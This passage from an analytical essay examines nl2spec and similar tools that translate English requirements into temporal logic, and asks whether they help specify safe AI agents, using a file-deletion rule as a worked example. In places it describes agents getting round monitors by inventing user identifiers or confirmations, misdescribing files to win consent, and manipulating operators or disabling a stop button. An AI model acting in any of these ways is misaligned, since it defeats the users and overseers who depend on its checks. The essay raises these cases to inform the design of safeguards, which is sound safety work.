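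Most of the remaining errors concern temporal operators that apply to too much or too little of the formula. Claude 4.5 still made them on the security requirements, and its scores there are inflated because Danso and colleagues leave out malformed formulas and those with the wrong propositions when they calculate accuracy. The percentages with supplied propositions are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that only 32 of the 56 requirements were counted. If so, the best score, 59%, represents 19 correct formulas out of 32, which is 34% of all 56 requirements.

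Quansah and Bonnah's results show that an automatic check establishes little without a reference formula. Their system checks that at least one trace satisfies each formula and at least one violates it. Although 86% of its outputs passed, only 28% were equivalent to the reference. The check cannot detect when a translator confuses "eventually" (F p) with "always" (G p), because both formulas pass.

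Mendoza and colleagues' study introducing ARTEMIS is the closest to engineering practice. They used 218 requirements from five sources, including a medical ventilator and an autopilot, and left out nl2spec's own benchmark because they considered it unrepresentative of real requirements. The scoring was generous, since a tool succeeded if any one of ten attempts matched any formula that experts considered plausible. The tools they compared included nl2spec, which they ran with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and without human corrections.

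On the 121 ventilator requirements, ARTEMIS with Gemini was 1.9 times as accurate as the best of the other tools, so nl2spec solved at most about 53% of them. On the 21 requirements from a robotics project, which were more complex, ARTEMIS with GPT-4.1 solved 38%, and nl2spec and the other tools solved none.

Claude 4.5 is the newest model in any of these studies, and much stronger ones have appeared since. They would probably make fewer mistakes with temporal operators, but under strict scoring they would still lose points wherever a sentence has two reasonable readings or the reference formula is wrong.

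## How much nl2spec helps with the specification problem in AI safety

Some AI safety researchers want guarantees for AI systems like those that formal verification gives for some ordinary software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites the operating-system kernel seL4, for which a mathematical proof of agreement with a formal specification provides strong assurance that it will not crash or do anything unsafe. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) define the corresponding goal for AI as systems that are provably correct with respect to mathematically specified requirements. They trace the field's main challenges to the inputs to verification, one of which is the property to be proved.

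*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's environment behaves, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation.

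In all of these approaches, the guarantee is only as good as the specification. The specification problem is how to state formally what a system should do, so that a system satisfying the statement does what people want. Cosler and colleagues built nl2spec for model checking, synthesis and runtime verification. They do not claim to solve the specification problem, and their paper does not discuss AI alignment.

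### Four conditions and one rule

Suppose an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, has access to someone's files and must follow the rule "delete nothing until the user confirms". A proof that the agent obeys the rule makes the files safe only if four conditions hold:

1. The agent satisfies the formula.
2. The formula says what the English says.
3. The propositions are grounded, so that "the agent deletes something" is true in the formula exactly when it is true of the files.
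4. The English captures what people want.

nl2spec addresses the second condition. Let d mean that the agent deletes something and c that the user confirms. With weak until, which allows for a user who never confirms, the direct translation is

¬d W c.

This formula places no limit on the agent after the first confirmation, so a single "yes" permits any number of deletions. Someone who wants a fresh confirmation each time needs

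(¬d W c) ∧ G(d → X(¬d W c)).

The added part renews the ban from the step after every deletion. In the table, nothing happens after the steps shown.

| Trace | One confirmation is enough: ¬d W c | Fresh confirmation each time |
|---|---|---|
| confirm, delete, delete | true | false |
| confirm, delete, confirm, delete | true | true |
| confirm, confirm, delete, delete | true | false |
| delete, confirm | false | false |

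On the trace "confirm, delete, delete", c holds at step 0, which satisfies ¬d W c. The stricter formula fails because the deletion at step 1 requires ¬d W c to hold at step 2, where the agent deletes again without a new confirmation. The third trace may surprise a user who has approved two deletions in advance, because the stricter formula requires a new confirmation between deletions, no matter how many came before the first.

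The English fits both formulas. A user who reviews the sub-translations might not notice the ambiguity, because "delete nothing" is ¬d and "the user confirms" is c in both.

### Making the agent obey

The first condition does not always require a proof about the language model. An engineer can put a monitor that stores one bit between the agent and its tools. The monitor sets the bit when the user confirms, clears it after a deletion, and blocks any deletion attempted while the bit is clear. The agent then satisfies the strict formula whatever the model tries to do, as long as every deletion goes through the monitor and every confirmation is real.

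Agents may look for ways around such a monitor. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents. In one study, a monitor blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. This was partly because agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. An agent under the deletion rule might likewise invent a confirmation, so the monitor should receive c directly from the user. The study tested only two open-weight models, and nobody has replicated its exact figures.

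Another problem is that nl2spec writes formulas for infinite traces, but an agent's task usually ends. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking how agents use tools, therefore evaluates formulas on finite traces. In the usual finite-trace version of LTL, X φ is false at the last step because no next step exists. An agent that gets a confirmation, deletes one file and stops would then violate the strict formula, although it did nothing wrong. A "weak next" operator, which is true at the last step, fixes this. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues found in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* that even experts make mistakes with finite traces.

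### Whether people can recognise a wrong formula

nl2spec accepts a formula when the user approves it, so the second condition depends on how well people read temporal logic. Greenman and colleagues studied this in four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students wrote questions for one another, and the researchers used the answers to identify likely misconceptions. The later rounds tested for these misconceptions, and in the last one students explained their reasoning aloud.

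One question was to write a formula that holds when a red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. With r for "the red light is on", a common wrong answer was F(r ∧ X G ¬r). This requires the light to be on in some state and off in every later one, but it allows the light to be on any number of times before that. Fifteen students and two researchers in formal methods made this kind of mistake. The formula reads so naturally that a user could easily approve it if a translator offered it.

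*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people judge a finished specification. For each Signal Temporal Logic specification for a team playing capture the flag on a grid, 62 participants decided whether every plan that satisfied it would win the game. If not, they had to say whether the specification allowed a losing plan or no plan at all. Each person judged 30 cases after instructions and practice questions.

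The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications, and they were wrong more often than right about those that allowed the team to lose. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

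Siu and colleagues suggest that some participants looked for one winning plan instead of considering all of them. The same habit would lead a reviewer to approve ¬d W c for the deletion rule, because the trace "confirm, delete" looks fine and satisfies the formula. The reviewer would notice the problem only by thinking of a trace that satisfies the formula but shouldn't.

Putting the specification into English did not solve this. Specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and the format made no significant difference to accuracy, although people preferred the text. A tool that translates its formulas back into English may therefore make users more comfortable without making them better reviewers. A follow-up paper, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried active learning, a teaching method, as an aid to validation. Its title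 suggests that active learning did not remove the difficulty.

These experiments do not measure how often nl2spec's users would approve a wrong formula. Most of the capture-the-flag players had little background in formal methods, and all were new to the task. They also had to judge whether a specification guaranteed a win, which is harder than comparing a formula with a sentence. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to real robots.

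### Making review easier

Defenders of tools like nl2spec can reply that people can have help when they review a long formula. For example, nl2spec and SynthTL divide it into small pieces, but there is little evidence that this makes people more accurate. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity on accuracy, although they tested a fairly narrow range, from 17 to 49 symbols.

The evidence for example traces is stronger. When Greenman and colleagues asked whether a given trace satisfied a formula, they identified misconceptions in 64 of 513 answers from the class of 57 (12%) and 4 of 116 from the researchers (3%). Both rates are far below the groups' error rates for writing formulas, though guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right. Greenman and colleagues also think asking people for one satisfying and one violating trace might have prevented some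 errors in translating formulas into English.

Experience from engineering also supports this. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates example signals that satisfy a formula. Even users with backgrounds in logic found it useful for formalising dangerous driving situations, though they did not compare it with working without the tool. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), people taught robots table-setting tasks interactively, and the robots inferred LTL formulas from the training. All participants succeeded, and the median similarity between the robot's final estimate and the true formula was 0.83. These trials were small, and the researchers chose the task, so the participants did not have to decide what they wanted.

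For the deletion rule, a tool like ARTEMIS could show the user the trace "confirm, delete, delete" and ask whether to allow it. But the tool would select that trace only if both formulas were already among its candidates.

LTLGuard, by Andresel and colleagues, includes consistency checks that find contradictions between requirements. These checks would not help here, because the strict deletion formula implies the loose one, and an agent that never deletes anything satisfies both.

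### What the survey of agents adds

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making language-model agents safe. They report that models write syntactically correct LTL more than 90% of the time, but often with the wrong meaning. A model checker may then find no violation in an unsafe plan, giving false assurance. For example, ¬d W c forbids deletion only before the first confirmation, so the checker would pass a plan to confirm once and then delete everything.

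The survey's most striking figures concern PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, rather than LTL. On one benchmark, 96.1% of GPT-4o's outputs were syntactically valid but only 24.8% were correct, and the best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. The survey adds no new measurement of how accurately models write LTL. It cites nl2spec's own results and warns that these are not comparable with the PDDL figures.

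In their survey, Dantas and colleagues use GRADE, a scale developed for medical research, to rate the evidence for the field's nine main claims. Seven get the lowest rating, "very low", including the PDDL result. The claim about correct LTL syntax is one of the two rated "moderate". Even these ratings are generous, because they start each claim at "high", while GRADE starts observational studies at "low".

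One reviewer originally selected the survey's studies. In a later check, three of the survey's authors independently screened a new set of search results, and all three judged nl2spec outside the survey's scope because it involves no agent that makes plans. They kept it anyway, and they recommend interactive tools such as nl2spec for reviewing specifications before deployment. This advice is sensible, but nl2spec's results do not show that such a review would catch mistakes, because the people making the corrections knew the answers.

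### What counts as a deletion

Accuracy in the benchmarks fell most on grounding, the third condition, and grounding the deletion rule is harder than getting its logic right. *AgentLTL* takes its propositions from the log of an agent's tool calls. For example, one proposition is true when the agent calls the search tool with the query "foo". An engineer could similarly define d as true when the agent calls the tool that deletes files.

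That definition is precise and easy to check, but it misses many ways to destroy a file's contents. If the agent can type commands, it can remove a file without using that tool. It can also overwrite the file with an empty one. In both cases the contents are gone and d is false, so the monitor reports no deletion and the proof still holds.

A broader definition of "deletion" would count any action that makes data unrecoverable. This is closer to what the user cares about, but the monitor would need information about backups. Moving a file to a recycle bin would not count, unless the bin empties itself after 30 days. AgentLTL lets engineers write their own test functions, and one function could cover many such cases. That function's code would then define "deletion", and nl2spec does not write or check that code.

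The proposition c has a similar gap, since it does not record what the user agreed to. Permission to delete an old draft should not cover a finished thesis. The rule needs a separate condition for each file f:

for every f: ¬delete(f) W confirm(f).

AgentLTL can express this because its formulas can range over values in the log, such as file names. In plain LTL, an engineer would need separate propositions for each file.

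In guaranteed-safe AI, grounding also depends on the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires this model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. If a folder synchronises with a colleague's computer but the model omits that link, the agent could delete the colleague's files despite a valid proof in the model that they are safe. Someone therefore has to know which parts of the world are relevant to the specification, though the model need not describe the rest.

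### Deception and loss of human control

Even a well-grounded formula can fail the fourth condition. Under the strict rule, a user who is deleting hundreds of temporary files may soon click "yes" without reading. The agent might also describe a folder of family photos as temporary files and get a real confirmation from the user. The user wanted to approve deletions knowingly, but the log does not record what they understood.

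Deception is an extreme case of this. "The assistant never deceives the user" translates into G ¬p, where p means that the assistant deceives the user. nl2spec would probably get this right, but the formula contributes almost nothing because the difficulty is in deciding when p is true. That may depend on what the assistant knows and what it is trying to make the user believe.

LTL is also poorly suited to specifying human control, because it describes what happens on a trace, not what people could have done. The formula G(s → X o) means that whenever an operator presses stop, the system is off at the next step. It is true even on a trace where the agent persuades the operator never to press stop, or disables the button so that it can't be pressed.

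Other logics can express more. In computation tree logic (CTL), which describes branching futures, the formula AG EF o means that from every reachable state, at least one possible future leads to shutdown. But that future might depend on the agent's cooperation. Alternating-time temporal logic can express that the operators can force a shutdown whatever the agent does. However, Dantas and colleagues note that when agents have incomplete information about one another and remember everything they have observed, model checking for this logic is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. They consider incomplete information the realistic case for language-model agents.

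Advocates of formal guarantees can answer that a specification can be useful without a general definition of deception or control. In a narrow domain, engineers can specify limits on things they can measure, such as the pressure in a tank. seL4 shows that a guarantee about a restricted set of failures can be valuable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows for several specifications or a probability distribution over them, so a developer doesn't have to be certain that any single one is right. Where two readings differ in strictness, the developer can choose the safer one. For the deletion rule, the developer would enforce the strict formula and accept some unnecessary requests for confirmation.

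They can add that AI will help write the specifications. Models can already propose formulas and look for ambiguities, and better models will probably make fewer translation errors. Dantas and colleagues suggest that future tools could also infer rules from logs of safe and unsafe behaviour or extract them from regulations, and that developers could share libraries of common rules.

A sceptic would reply that the hard part comes before translation, when someone has to decide what counts as harm and whose wishes the rule should serve. Dantas and colleagues point out that a specification based on company policy may protect the business at its users' expense, a bias that even a perfect translation would preserve.

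Specifications written with AI assistance still need an independent check. Dantas and colleagues argue that testing whether a specification is correct in a new domain requires a correct formalisation of that domain, which developers lack. A model that both writes the specification and designs the system could build the same misunderstanding into each. Greenman and colleagues warn that when a system and its formula are wrong in the same way, verification produces no counterexample to alert the user.

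The sceptics' case is strongest for harms like deception, where the formula is trivial and nearly all the work is in defining its propositions. It is weaker for rules about the order of observable actions, such as confirmations and deletions. The logic of these rules does lead to mistakes, and a tool that shows alternative translations can prevent some of them.
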